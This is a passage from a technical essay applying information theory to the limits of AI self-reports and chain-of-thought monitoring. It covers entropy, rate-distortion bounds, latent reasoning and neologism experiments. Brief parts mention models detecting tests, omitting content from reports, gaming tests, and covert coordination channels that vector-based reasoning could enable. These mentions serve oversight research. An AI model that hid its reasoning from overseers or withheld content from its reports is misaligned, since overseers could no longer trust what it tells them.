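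But a low-entropy token may still be needed. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested methods that shorten a chain of thought by removing steps according to their entropy and found no consistent advantage over removing steps at random.

### What a token reveals about the state

The information that a token $Y$ gives about a hidden state $h$ is

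$$I(h;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h).$$

The first term is the entropy of the token after averaging its probabilities over all the states the reader considers possible. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the state is fixed, which comes entirely from random sampling.

Wang and Zhao computed the second term. They measured the entropy of the model's output distribution at each position, and the hidden state fixes that distribution. The 1.24 bits per token in QwQ-32B's reasoning are therefore sampling noise. To find how much a token reveals about the hidden state, we subtract this noise from the token's total entropy, which depends on what the reader already knows. For a reader with the weights and the full text, only one hidden state is possible, so the two terms are equal and the token reveals nothing about the state, consistent with the determinism argument.

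Suppose a model is equally likely to be in either of two states, "test" or "ordinary use", and must answer "yes" or "no" when someone asks whether it is being tested. The sampling software divides the model's token scores by a setting called temperature before applying the softmax. Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and at temperature 0 the software always selects the most probable token.

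If the probability of "yes" is 0.8 in the test state and 0.2 in ordinary use, then at temperature 0 the answer identifies the state and carries 1 bit. At temperature 1, "yes" and "no" are still equally common overall, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. But 0.72 bits of that is sampling noise, so the answer reveals only 0.28 bits about the state.

Temperature 0 is not always better. The second row of the table shows a model that is more likely to answer "yes" than "no" in both states, though the probability of "yes" is higher in one of them.

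| P("yes") in test state | P("yes") in ordinary use | Information at temperature 0 | Information at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 bits | 0.09 bits |

In that case, the model always answers "yes" at temperature 0, so its answer gives no information about which state it is in. A sampled answer gives a little, because "no" is four times as likely in ordinary use as in a test.

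Both effects may be at work in real self-reports. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, asked eight open models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with probes, small classifiers that read one property from the activations. A digit can carry at most 3.32 bits. With greedy decoding, the digits had an entropy of only 0.53 to 1.06 bits, depending on the concept, because the models kept giving the same few answers. Sampling at temperature 0.8 raised the range to 0.87 to 1.69 bits. For happiness, though, the sampled digits correlated slightly less with the probe than the greedy ones did (0.31 against 0.35), so the added variety was probably mostly noise.

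### The budget for a whole report

A 150-token paragraph can carry at most about 2,600 bits, or 17.2 bits per token. If its entropy is 3 bits per token, an illustrative figure, the total is 450 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes up roughly 16,000 bits even when each number is rounded to 4 bits, and 33,000 when rounded to 8. Researchers have used optimisation to store about 4,900 recoverable bits in a vector of that width.

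Not all of the 450 bits are about the state. Information adds up along a text by the chain rule, which *IAPO* (2026) uses to credit each token of a reasoning text with what it adds about the final answer. With the hidden state in place of the answer, and $R$ for the report, the rule is

$$I(h;R) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(h; y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each token adds only the information that earlier tokens have not revealed. A sentence that rephrases the previous one adds almost none. The same is true of an opening that the model would have written in any state. If sampling noise were 1.24 bits per token, the figure for QwQ-32B's reasoning, it would account for 186 of the 450 bits and leave 264.

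Even those 264 bits include everything about the report that varies with the state, such as its topic and tone. A reader who has the transcript could predict much of that, so the report might give them only a few dozen new bits. That is still plenty if those bits carry the information the reader needs, since one bit is enough to encode whether the state represents the conversation as a test.

### Wider outputs

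A reader can get more from a model than one sampled text, and token probabilities add the most. In the second row of the table, a reader who sees that "yes" had a probability of 0.6 knows the state for certain and gains 1 bit, compared with 0.09 from a sampled answer. The full set of probabilities can reveal far more. The model computes its token scores by multiplying the output matrix by the final hidden state, so a model with 152,000 tokens and a state 4,096 numbers wide produces 152,000 equations in 4,096 unknowns. (The probabilities fix the scores only up to a shared constant, which adds one unknown.) A reader who has the output matrix can in general solve these equations for the state, up to rounding. This recovers only the last layer's vector, which the reader still has to interpret.

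Martorell and Bianchi used the probabilities more modestly and kept the report readable by replacing the single digit with the average of the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. This expected rating correlated with the probe at 0.44 for happiness and 0.39 for interest, compared with 0.35 and 0.28 for the greedy digit. For focus and impulsivity, the correlations were 0.12 or lower with either method.

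Repeated samples approximate the probabilities when a service does not provide them. In the first row of the table, one answer at temperature 1 gives 0.28 bits, three independent answers give 0.59 and ten give 0.93. Each additional answer adds less because the samples can reveal no more than the distribution they come from, and at temperature 0 repetition adds nothing. Each sample must start from the same point in the conversation, since otherwise the earlier answers become part of the context.

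Follow-up questions lengthen the report and let the reader choose what it covers, but they also change the model's state. Martorell and Bianchi compared probe readings after a rating question with those after the user's real next message. The question shifted the readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last response shifted them just as much. The model can still attend to its earlier internal vectors when it answers, but extra answers add bits about the original state only if the model draws on that state.

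### Does the narrow channel limit the model?

The *AI 2027* scenario presented the 17-bit token as a limit on both the model's own reasoning and what people can read. Researchers disagree about how much that limit matters.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) give the clearest account of how a model depends on its own text. They compare the model to a person with memory loss, as *AI 2027* does. In their version, the person is solving a problem on a whiteboard, forgets everything every ten seconds, and may add one word to the board before each reset. The board stands for the sequence of tokens, which they call the sole carrier of information between runs of the model. They argue that the key-value cache does not change this, because it holds only what the model could recompute from the tokens.

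This is a real handicap for some tasks. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that choose each token from the preceding text and, optionally, $k$ bits of private memory. An ordinary program can pick two large primes at random, print their product and then print the primes. A generator with no private memory has to factor the product after printing it, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently for large numbers on an ordinary computer. It could avoid the problem by writing the primes first. Arnon and colleagues prove that a generator without memory can approximate one with $k$ bits, but in their construction the size of the computation grows by a factor of about $2^k$. Replacing ten bits of memory would make the computation about a thousand times larger, and replacing a hundred bits would make it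 about $10^{30}$ times larger.

The opposing view starts from attention, which lets later steps reuse results that the model has already computed and cached. In the terms of the previous section, the cache adds usable information but no Shannon information. The whiteboard analogy leaves this out, because the person in the room has to start each interval from scratch.

Experiments with filler tokens show that models use this. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on systems of equations, with its written reasoning switched off. The researchers told it to produce meaningless filler before answering, which it did in 71 per cent of attempts. In those attempts, accuracy rose from 28.7 per cent to 39.2 per cent with 25 dots and to 45.8 per cent with 25 counting tokens. The dots contain no information about the equations, so the gain presumably came from computation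 at their positions, which the model could use through attention when it answered. On the paper's tasks, filler helped only when it came after the question, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the problem.

The effect depends on the filler and the task. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B. On four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 per cent, while lists of animals or fruits cut it to nearly zero. On another arithmetic task, no filler helped. According to the paper, some fillers change the answer by putting the model into a different mode of behaviour, so not every change in accuracy is evidence of hidden computation.

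Filler cannot remove the limit on depth that *AI 2027* describes, so the narrow channel still matters when a chain of reasoning has more steps than the model has layers. It is less clear whether the channel is the obstacle in those cases. *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese* proposes turning each vector into several tokens or a whole sentence. A commenter on the essay doubts that the channel is the obstacle, arguing that models could easily pack more into their chains of thought and that reinforcement learning should have found ways to do so, yet the text remains repetitive and low in entropy.

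That argument is suggestive, but the per-token entropies that Wang and Zhao report support it less than they seem to. Suppose a model computes at layer 60 that an intermediate result is 42, and writes "42" with probability 1. The token has zero entropy, but writing it was the only way to make the result available to layer 1. Low entropy shows that the text and the weights determine the next token, but not that the early layers could have worked without that token.

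A more direct test is to widen the channel and see whether the model improves. So far the results are mixed:

- *Why Limit the Residual Stream to Layers and Not Tokens?* trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on questions that require combining several facts. The vector-based method Coconut got 10.4 per cent right and ordinary written reasoning 11.0 per cent. The paper blames Coconut's habit of overwriting its intermediate vectors at every pass, and reports consistent gains from adding a persistent memory.
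- Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, report that latent reasoning scores 97.0 per cent on ProsQA, a test that rewards exploring several paths at once, but 34.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They explain that keeping options open helps the search but lets errors accumulate in exact calculation.
- *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) feeds back a weighted blend of several tokens' embeddings. This preserved more information in the hidden states and improved most tasks, but it did worse than ordinary generation on a puzzle that requires careful tallying.

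The best recent result for vectors comes from Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*. They note that earlier latent methods matched written reasoning on small models but fell behind above a billion parameters, and that the gap grew with size. Their system, LOTUS, puts blank positions between the question and the answer and runs the model over them several times, adding the final vectors back into the input each time. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored within a point of written reasoning on GSM8K and did better on average on mathematics tests from outside its training set. The main gain was speed, since LOTUS works on all the steps in parallel and finished the thinking phase 2.5 times as fast. But training had matched each of its vectors to a token of a written solution, and without that supervision the method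 fell behind written reasoning.

Theoretical results also favor latent reasoning for some problems and written reasoning for others. Fan and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer can use latent reasoning to decide whether two points in a network are connected, with a number of steps proportional to the network's size. The known written method needs a number proportional to the square of that size. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) finds that latent reasoning suits problems that can be split into parts and solved in parallel, while written reasoning can do approximate counting by random sampling. Sampling noise can therefore be useful to the model even though it reduces the information a reader gets.

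This doesn't show that the extra bandwidth is worthless, because text starts with a large advantage. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that models learn from a huge amount of written reasoning, while no comparable body of vectors exists. Recurrence also makes pre-training harder to run in parallel. The essay adds that separate words may be easier to correct than continuous vectors, which would be a benefit of the bottleneck itself. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) suggests that a model can get the efficiency of latent reasoning from discrete tokens that are not ordinary language, so some of the savings credited to vectors may come from giving up English prose. In these experiments, which used small models and short problems, the channel's training seems to have mattered more than its width.

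### What the outside reader learns

Extra tokens can help a model reason without giving a reader more information. Kimi K2.5 gained more than 10 percentage points from a row of dots, though an observer could learn nothing about the equations from them. Conversely, publishing a model's token probabilities would give an observer more information without changing the model's reasoning. The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that hidden states usually explain a model's reasoning better than its visible text does, except when a task requires the model to write out the intermediate steps. If so, a model could reason very well through a narrow text channel while the reader learned little about how it did so.

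The text may also mean something different to the model than to a reader. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, each from the ones before it. The program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back, and it would work just as well. But an observer would see 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and draw the wrong conclusions. Even the unaltered sequence lists only the results, not the rule that produced them.

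A narrow channel can help the reader, because a model without private memory has to write down, in some form, any random choice it will need later, and an overseer might find it. Arnon and colleagues prove that generators with little private memory cannot set up certain kinds of secret cryptographic channel, and suggest this limit as a safeguard against covert coordination between AI agents. Designs that pass large vectors from step to step would weaken that safeguard, even if their reports had the same number of tokens.

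## Specifying the compression problem: what is encoded, and for whom

Whether 450 bits are enough for a report depends on what the report has to describe, what its reader already knows and which questions it must answer. Each of these can change the required number of bits enormously. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) surveys a branch of engineering built on the same idea, which judges a message by how much it helps the receiver with a task, so sending an exact copy of the original may waste bandwidth.

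### Choosing the source

The simplest source is a single activation. It suits descriptions because a natural language autoencoder takes one vector as input. Questions to a model usually cover more than one activation. If someone asks a model why it refused a request, the answer concerns a trajectory, meaning the activations at many layers and positions. A thousand tokens passing through 32 layers of width 4,096 produce 32,000 vectors, which take about 2.1 billion bits to store, although the text that determines them holds at most 17,000 bits. A report on a trajectory also has to convey order, for example that the model first represented the request as harmless and later as dangerous.

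The bound also depends on the choice of conversations, so a bound computed on one set need not hold for another. If half of the conversations are tests, then whether a given conversation is a test has an entropy of 1 bit. If one in a thousand is a test, the entropy is 0.011 bits, and a code tuned to that population uses almost no bits on average to encode it.

The overseer often wants to know a fact about the model, such as whether it believes it is being tested, and cares about the vector only as evidence of that fact. Traces of the belief may be spread over many layers and positions.

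### A fact seen through noise

Roland Dobrushin and Boris Tsybakov introduced indirect source coding, also called remote source coding, in 1962. In this version of the compression problem, the encoder receives only an observation related to what the decoder must reconstruct. *Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2024) gives the example of an encoder that receives an image when the receiver needs only certain features of it. In a self-report, the fact the reader is trying to learn influences the hidden state, the writer turns the hidden state into text, and the reader infers the fact from the text.

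Kipnis, Rini and Goldsmith (2015), in *Indirect Rate-Distortion Function of a Binary i.i.d Source*, give the formula for a yes-or-no fact. Suppose that both answers are equally likely and that the observation points to the wrong one with probability $p$. If the reader may be wrong in a share $D$ of cases, where $D$ lies between $p$ and one half, the minimum rate is

$$R(D) = 1 - H_2\!\left(\frac{D-p}{1-2p}\right),$$

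where $H_2(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $x$. The table compares a writer who knows the fact with one whose observation is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

| Errors the reader accepts | Bits if the writer knows the fact | Bits if the observation is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| 11% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
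| 10% | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.71 | impossible |

When the observation is noisy, a report must be longer to reach the same accuracy. No report, however long, can bring the error below 10 per cent, because the observation lacks the information needed to do so. A report that is wrong one time in ten may therefore be a perfect account of an ambiguous state. To judge it fairly, we need to estimate the minimum possible error. The error of a good probe on the same activations gives an upper limit on that minimum, since a better probe might have a lower error.

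Treating the observation as the source and changing the penalties turns the indirect problem into an ordinary one. The new penalty for an answer is the chance that it is wrong, given the observation. When the observation points to "test", the answer "test" has a penalty of 0.1 and the answer "ordinary use" has a penalty of 0.9. For squared error, *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems* (2024) explains that the encoder can form its best estimate of the hidden quantity and then compress that estimate as if it were the source. The total error is the error of the estimate, which no extra bits can reduce, plus the error from compressing it. So a good report on a belief would give the best estimate of the belief without needing to reproduce the activations behind it.

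Some readers want to recover both the hidden fact and the observation. *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) sets a separate distortion limit for each and derives the rate needed to meet both limits. An auditor might use such a formula to require that a report establish whether the model believed it was being tested and also allow a rough reconstruction of the activation.

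The amount of noise depends on how researchers define "believes". If they define a belief as some function of all the activations, a writer with access to all of them sees it without noise, and errors can come only from looking at too few activations or computing the function badly. If they define it by what the model would do in various situations, the activations on one occasion may not be enough to determine it. Researchers who publish claims about what a model "believes" need to choose a definition before anyone can say how accurate a report could be.

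### What the reader already has

The reader of a report usually also has the transcript, which information theorists call side information. The report can leave out whatever the transcript already conveys.

Suppose a model's state contains an estimate of how upset the user is, on a scale from 0 to 7, with all eight levels equally likely. A reader without the transcript needs 3 bits to learn the level. Now suppose the reader can use the transcript to make a guess that is never more than one level off. A reader who guesses 4 knows the level is 3, 4 or 5. The writer can identify the level without knowing the guess, by sending the remainder when the level is divided by three. If the true level is 5, the remainder is 2, which rules out 3 and 4 because they leave remainders of 0 and 1. Any three neighbouring levels have different remainders, so the same method works for every guess. Three possible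 messages take at most $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits, so the transcript shortens the message by about 1.4 bits.

In 1976, Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv derived the general limit for lossy coding when only the decoder has the side information. The encoder may then need more bits than if it had the side information too. A model that reports on its own state usually has the transcript in its context, so it avoids most of those extra bits. But it has no access to the reader's other sources, such as server logs or probe readings, and most of its report may repeat what the reader has already learned from them.

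A report that relies on side information is also hard to use without it. A reader who lacks the transcript can't interpret the message "2" or its everyday equivalent, "the user is more upset than the messages suggest". Anyone who keeps reports for later audits would have to keep the transcripts too.

The transcript can reduce the number of bits the reader needs even when the writer sees the relevant fact only through noise. *Semantic Compression with Side Information* (2022) covers noisy observation and side information in one theorem, and indirect coding is the special case in which the side information is constant. A reader who has both the transcript and the weights needs no bits at all in Shannon's sense. A realistic bound must count as side information only what the reader can extract, which is the idea behind usable information.

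### Before and after the question

Some reports answer a specific question, and others have to serve whatever questions come up later. Ivry (2026), in *Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models*, gives a simple model of the difference. A recording contains two independent facts, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and a listener will ask about one of them. A compressor that doesn't know which must keep both, at a cost of $H(V_1, V_2)$ bits. If the compressor knows the question, it keeps only the fact in question, and its average cost is

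$$\lambda H(V_1) + (1-\lambda) H(V_2),$$

where $\lambda$ is the probability of a question about $V_1$. Applied to a hidden state, $V_1$ might be whether the conversation looks like a test, at 1 bit, and $V_2$ the user's mood on the eight-level scale, at 3 bits. A report for both possible questions needs 4 bits. If the two questions are equally likely, a report written in answer to one of them needs 2 bits on average. With a hundred such facts, the saving would be much larger.

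When a report is written before a question is asked, a reader who has only the report can't recover what it omits. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes this argument about verbal summaries of data. An analyst turns a table of insurance losses into a sentence, and a model then answers questions from the sentence. The sentence and the question limit how well any model can answer, so a better model doesn't help if the sentence omits the relevant figures. With a self-report, it may be possible to ask the model again if the earlier context is still available.

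Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, calculated how much it helps a prompt compressor to know the question the model will be asked. They considered a language model that they could use but not modify. The compressor replaces the prompt $x$ with a shorter text $m$, and the model answers the question from $m$. The rate is the length of $m$ as a fraction of the length of $x$, and the distortion measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one.

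A compressor may choose at random, so mathematically it is a table that gives, for each prompt, the probability of each possible replacement. The average length and the average distortion are both weighted sums of those probabilities. Minimising one weighted sum while keeping another below a limit is a linear program, a class of problem with well-known exact methods. This one was too big to solve directly, so Nagle and colleagues solved an equivalent problem, called the dual:

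$$D^*(R) = \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\left\{-\lambda R + \sum_x \min_m \left[D_{x,m} + \lambda R_{x,m}\right]\right\}.$$

$D_{x,m}$ and $R_{x,m}$ are the distortion and the relative length that result from replacing $x$ with $m$, each weighted by how often $x$ occurs. $\lambda$ is the weight on length. Suppose a prompt has three versions: the full text with distortion 0, a half-length version with distortion 0.1, and a version one tenth as long with distortion 0.5. The best version is the one with the lowest sum of distortion and $\lambda$ times relative length. This is the full text when $\lambda$ is 0.1, the half-length version when it is 0.3, and the shortest version when it is 2. Once $\lambda$ is set, each prompt can be handled separately. Only finitely many values of $\lambda$ matter, because the best version of each prompt changes at only a few of them.

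The researchers used strings of four to ten binary digits as prompts so that they could compute the limit exactly. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer seven questions about the strings, such as how many 1s a string contains or whether it is a palindrome. Most existing compression methods were far from the limit. The best method, which the researchers designed, took the question as input and adjusted the length of the prompt to suit it. It was the only method in the comparison that beat the best possible compressor without access to the question.

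They also tested ten short English prompts with four questions each. They considered only compressed prompts made by deleting tokens, because a vocabulary of 32,000 allows far too many other texts. On the binary strings, the same restriction hardly changed the limit. The ideal compressor that knew the question achieved much lower distortion than the full prompt with about 70 per cent fewer tokens. The ideal compressor that did not know the question also improved on the full prompt, but with only about 40 per cent fewer tokens. Shorter prompts could beat the full one because the answering model was imperfect and sometimes did better with less text.

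This set-up fits reports better than Shannon's in one respect. In Shannon's theory, the engineer can design both the encoder and the decoder, while Nagle and colleagues had to accept the decoder as it was. A report for a human overseer has the same constraint, since nobody can redesign the overseer. But Nagle and colleagues compressed text rather than activations, and their work dates from December 2024 and used a small model that was already a year old.

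Later work supports the main finding in theory but qualifies it in practice. *The risk of KV cache compression* (Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2026) studies summaries of the key-value cache, which later positions search using vectors called queries. It proves that once attention can pick out individual tokens sharply, a compressor with no information about future queries cannot improve on the worst-case guarantee of random sampling, however redundant the cache is. A compressor with information about which queries are likely can do much better.

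But in *Query Independent Variable Rate Visual Token Coding* (2026), a method that compresses an image without using the question matched the accuracy of one that uses it. According to the paper, this matters most when the compressed version has to remain useful after the original question, as an archived report would. Ivry explains that both results can hold because knowing the question never hurts with ideal compression, but in a real system the advantage can vanish or reverse. This can happen, for example, when different questions depend on the same information or when the answering model can't use what the compressor kept.

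When a self-report answers a question, the question becomes part of the context and changes the model's state, as Martorell and Bianchi found with their rating questions. The question also shows the model what the reader is looking for, which could make it easier to give the expected answer. A report written without a question avoids both problems but has to spread its bits over everything the reader might want to know.

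### Fifty questions

Suppose an overseer has a fixed list of 50 yes-or-no questions about a hidden state. There are $2^{50}$ possible sets of answers, so 50 bits always suffice. Three tokens from Qwen's vocabulary can carry up to 51.6 bits, so they would be enough if writer and reader agreed on a code. Plain English would take longer, but 50 answers of "yes" or "no" still fit in a short paragraph. If the reader could already predict each answer from the transcript with 90 per cent accuracy, the answers would require at most about 23 bits.

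So when the questions are known, the size of the hidden state hardly matters. A vector that takes up 65,536 bits of storage does not need a long report if the overseer wants only 50 bits of it. The argument that a model's words are too few to describe its state is therefore weak for this kind of audit. A wrong answer to one of the listed questions must have some other cause. For example, the state may not determine the answer, or the model may not report what it represents.

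The gap becomes serious when the overseer doesn't know in advance which questions matter. Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no questions with independent answers, about a state rich enough to hold them all. A report that answers every question needs 10,000 bits, or more than 3,000 tokens of English at 3 bits each. Picking out one question takes only $\log_2 10{,}000 = 13.3$ bits, and the answer takes 1 bit more. An overseer who knows what to ask can therefore get any one answer in a conversation by exchanging about 14 bits.

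Nobody has a complete catalogue of what a language model's hidden states contain. The most worrying contents may be things no overseer has thought of, such as an unexpected goal or an unfamiliar way of gaming a test. Only a very general question, such as "Is there anything I should know?", can bring these up, and it leaves the model to choose what to include. Because the report's length is limited, the model has to leave most things out, and a reader can't tell whether it omitted something because it was unimportant or for some other reason.

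### English as a codebook

An efficient code gives short messages to common items and long ones to rare items. If an item has probability $p$, the ideal length is $-\log_2 p$ bits. English works roughly like this for the things people often talk about, but nobody designed it for the contents of a transformer. If a model's states have the distribution $p$ and the code suits a different distribution $q$, the average waste is

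$$\sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \text{ bits.}$$

Suppose some content is present in one out of eight states, so 3 bits would be enough to encode it. If people mention it so rarely that English encodes it as a one-in-a-million event, expressing it takes about 20 bits, 17 more than necessary.

We can expect this kind of waste wherever a model's distinctions don't match human ones. For example, a state can contain the same feature at many different strengths, while English has coarse words such as "slightly", "fairly" and "very". A state may also combine dozens of features that no single phrase describes. Prystawski and colleagues describe some beliefs in their simulations as "hard to talk about", even though the learners used channels designed for exactly the beliefs they had to pass on, and English wasn't designed to describe hidden states.

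One remedy is to extend the codebook. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), a position paper, proposes coining words for concepts that people and models don't share. Its method adds a new token to the vocabulary and uses it in ordinary sentences in the prompt. Training adjusts the token's embedding until the model responds as the concept requires. The rest of the model stays frozen, so its output is unchanged when the new word is absent.

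In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained vectors for new words that stood for flattery, wrong answers, text length and more complex concepts, and showed that the words controlled the model's behaviour. They then asked the model what each word meant. It described a word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. This resembles compression followed by decompression, with the trained vector as the original, the English description as the code and the model itself as the decoder.

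Some descriptions passed that check but made no sense to people. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes one such case, involving a word for single-sentence answers. The model gave "lack" as a synonym, and adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question made the replies much shorter. "Lack" worked well as a one-word code for the model, though a human reader would have learned nothing from it. Measuring how much a report preserves therefore requires specifying whether the decoder is a person or a model.

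A new word could in principle reduce a paragraph to one token, but people would first have to learn what it means, and they might misunderstand it. Also, these experiments tested the words mainly as instructions to the model. To use a word in self-reports, the model would have to produce it when, and only when, its state contained the matching content.

### Why people find experiences hard to describe

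Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Sources of richness and ineffability for phenomenally conscious states*, use information theory to explain why people's conscious experiences seem full of detail yet hard to put into words. They define the richness of an experience $S$ as its entropy, $H(S)$, and its ineffability as $H(S \mid M)$, the uncertainty that remains after a verbal message $M$. A rich experience is therefore not ineffable if the message is long enough to describe it fully. If $S$ is instead a model's hidden state and $M$ is its report, $H(S \mid M)$ measures the information that the report leaves out.

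In this account of working memory, much of the loss happens before speech. Activity follows a path through possible brain states until it settles near an attractor, a stable pattern that draws in nearby activity. Many paths lead to the same attractor, so the attractor holds less information than the path. Attractors are also discrete, so words can label them. Speech depends on the attractor alone, so a verbal report can't recover the information about the experience that was lost as the activity settled, and it may lose more. Saying that one "saw a fat cat", for example, leaves out the cat's colour and pose and most of the scene.

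A discrete code can still preserve what matters for a particular task. Ji and colleagues cite a 2012 study of the auditory cortex of mice, in which small groups of neurons each had one to three patterns of response, with abrupt switches between them. A classifier given only each group's pattern identified sounds with 86.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.3 per cent when given the full activity. The discrete code therefore loses almost nothing if the source is the identity of the sound, but it may lose a great deal if the source is the activity itself.

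The comparison with language models is imperfect. A transformer turns its state into something discrete when it samples a token, but there is no evidence here that its activations settle into attractors first. Researchers can also record all of a model's activations and compare them with its words, which nobody can do with a human brain. Philosophers also disagree about how much there is to lose in the human case. Some think experience is far richer than working memory, while others think it contains no more. The definition of ineffability is compatible with either view.

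The amount of information lost can also depend on the listener. The harder it is to specify the speaker's mind given the listener's, the higher the upper bound on what the listener may fail to recover. Ji and colleagues use this to explain why someone blind from birth may learn little from a description of seeing red. A person reading a model's report may be in a similar position, since human brains and transformers work so differently. But the theorem gives only an upper bound, so it allows for a large loss without proving that one occurs.

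Ji and colleagues add that a brain could estimate roughly how much information it is losing, which would explain why people say they can't fully put an experience into words. A model might also be able to report that its description is incomplete, and researchers could check that claim against its activations.

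## Computing the rate-distortion bound

Given a source, a reader and a distortion measure, one can in principle calculate how short a report could be. The easiest case is a Gaussian source, whose values follow the bell curve, with squared error as the distortion measure. Real hidden states are not Gaussian, but the Gaussian answer is still useful because the direction of its error is known.

### A single number

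Suppose the original is one number $X$ with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and the reader may be off by $D$ on average, measured as squared error. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, a chapter of their textbook on information theory, find the minimum rate by bounding the mutual information between $X$ and its reconstruction $\hat{X}$:

$$I(X;\hat{X}) = h(X) - h(X-\hat{X} \mid \hat{X}) \;\ge\; h(X) - h(X-\hat{X}) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e D).$$

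Here $h$ is differential entropy, the measure of spread from the discussion of rounding. The first inequality holds because knowing $\hat{X}$ can only reduce the uncertainty about the error $X-\hat{X}$. The second holds because, of all errors with an average square of $D$, a Gaussian one has the largest differential entropy. Both become equalities if the error is Gaussian and independent of the reconstruction, and such a reconstruction exists. The minimum rate is therefore

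$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D} \quad \text{for } D \le \sigma^2.$$

If the reader tolerates an error of $\sigma^2$ or more, the rate is zero, since guessing the mean every time is good enough.

Solving the formula for $D$ gives $D = \sigma^2 \, 2^{-2R}$, so each extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter. One bit per number gives an FVE of 0.75, two bits give 0.94 and three give 0.98.

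Cover and Thomas also explain the formula geometrically. A list of $n$ such numbers is a point that almost always lies inside a sphere of radius $\sqrt{n\sigma^2}$. Each message stands for one reconstruction, which is good enough for every point in a smaller sphere of radius $\sqrt{nD}$ around it. Covering the large sphere takes at least $(\sigma^2/D)^{n/2}$ small ones, and the logarithm of this number is $n$ times the formula above.

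### Dividing bits among many numbers

A hidden state has thousands of components with different variances, so an encoder has to decide how many bits each one gets. For independent Gaussian components, the solution is called reverse water-filling. It sets a single level $\lambda$ and gives component $i$

$$R_i = \max\left(0,\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\lambda}\right) \text{ bits,}$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the errors add up to the total the reader allows. Picture a row of columns, each as tall as the variance of its component, standing in water of depth $\lambda$. The part of a column under water is the error that remains. A column that rises above the surface gets bits, and a column entirely under water gets none.

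A small amount of extra rate removes a fixed share of a component's remaining error, so it removes most where the remaining error is largest. The best encoder therefore starts with the component of greatest variance and gives it every bit until its error falls to the variance of the second. It then divides the bits between those two until their errors fall to the variance of the third, and so on. A component whose variance is below the water level gets no bits, because its error is already smaller than the error left in each component the encoder describes. Bits used on it would reduce the total error more if they went to those components instead.

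The components of a real state are correlated, so the method has to use the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix instead of the raw coordinates. The components along these eigenvectors vary independently, at least if the states are Gaussian, and the eigenvalues take the place of the variances.

### How many bits for an FVE of 0.70?

Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide, is a good test case because researchers have trained natural language autoencoders on it. One reached an FVE of 0.70 with descriptions of at most 150 tokens.

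Suppose the model's states were Gaussian with the same variance in all 3,584 directions. An FVE of 0.70 leaves 30 per cent of the variance as error, so the minimum is

$$3{,}584 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{0.3} \approx 3{,}100 \text{ bits.}$$

With the 2,580 bits or so that a 150-token text can hold at most, the best possible FVE would be

$$1 - 2^{-2 \times 2{,}580/3{,}584} \approx 0.63.$$

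At a more realistic 450 bits, or 3 bits per token, the limit would be 0.16. The descriptions did better than the highest of these limits, so the states cannot be even close to equal-variance Gaussians.

The released verbaliser for the same model supports the same conclusion. Its model card, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives an FVE of 0.752 on the training data for the residual stream after block 20. With equal variances, reaching that FVE would take about 3,600 bits, or 1,200 tokens of English at 3 bits each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8 for the autoencoders they evaluated, with descriptions of under 500 tokens.

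To see how unequal the variances must be, suppose some directions have equal variance and the rest have none. An FVE of 0.70 at 450 bits is then possible with at most about 520 equal-variance directions. With the 264 bits left after subtracting sampling noise, the limit drops to about 300.

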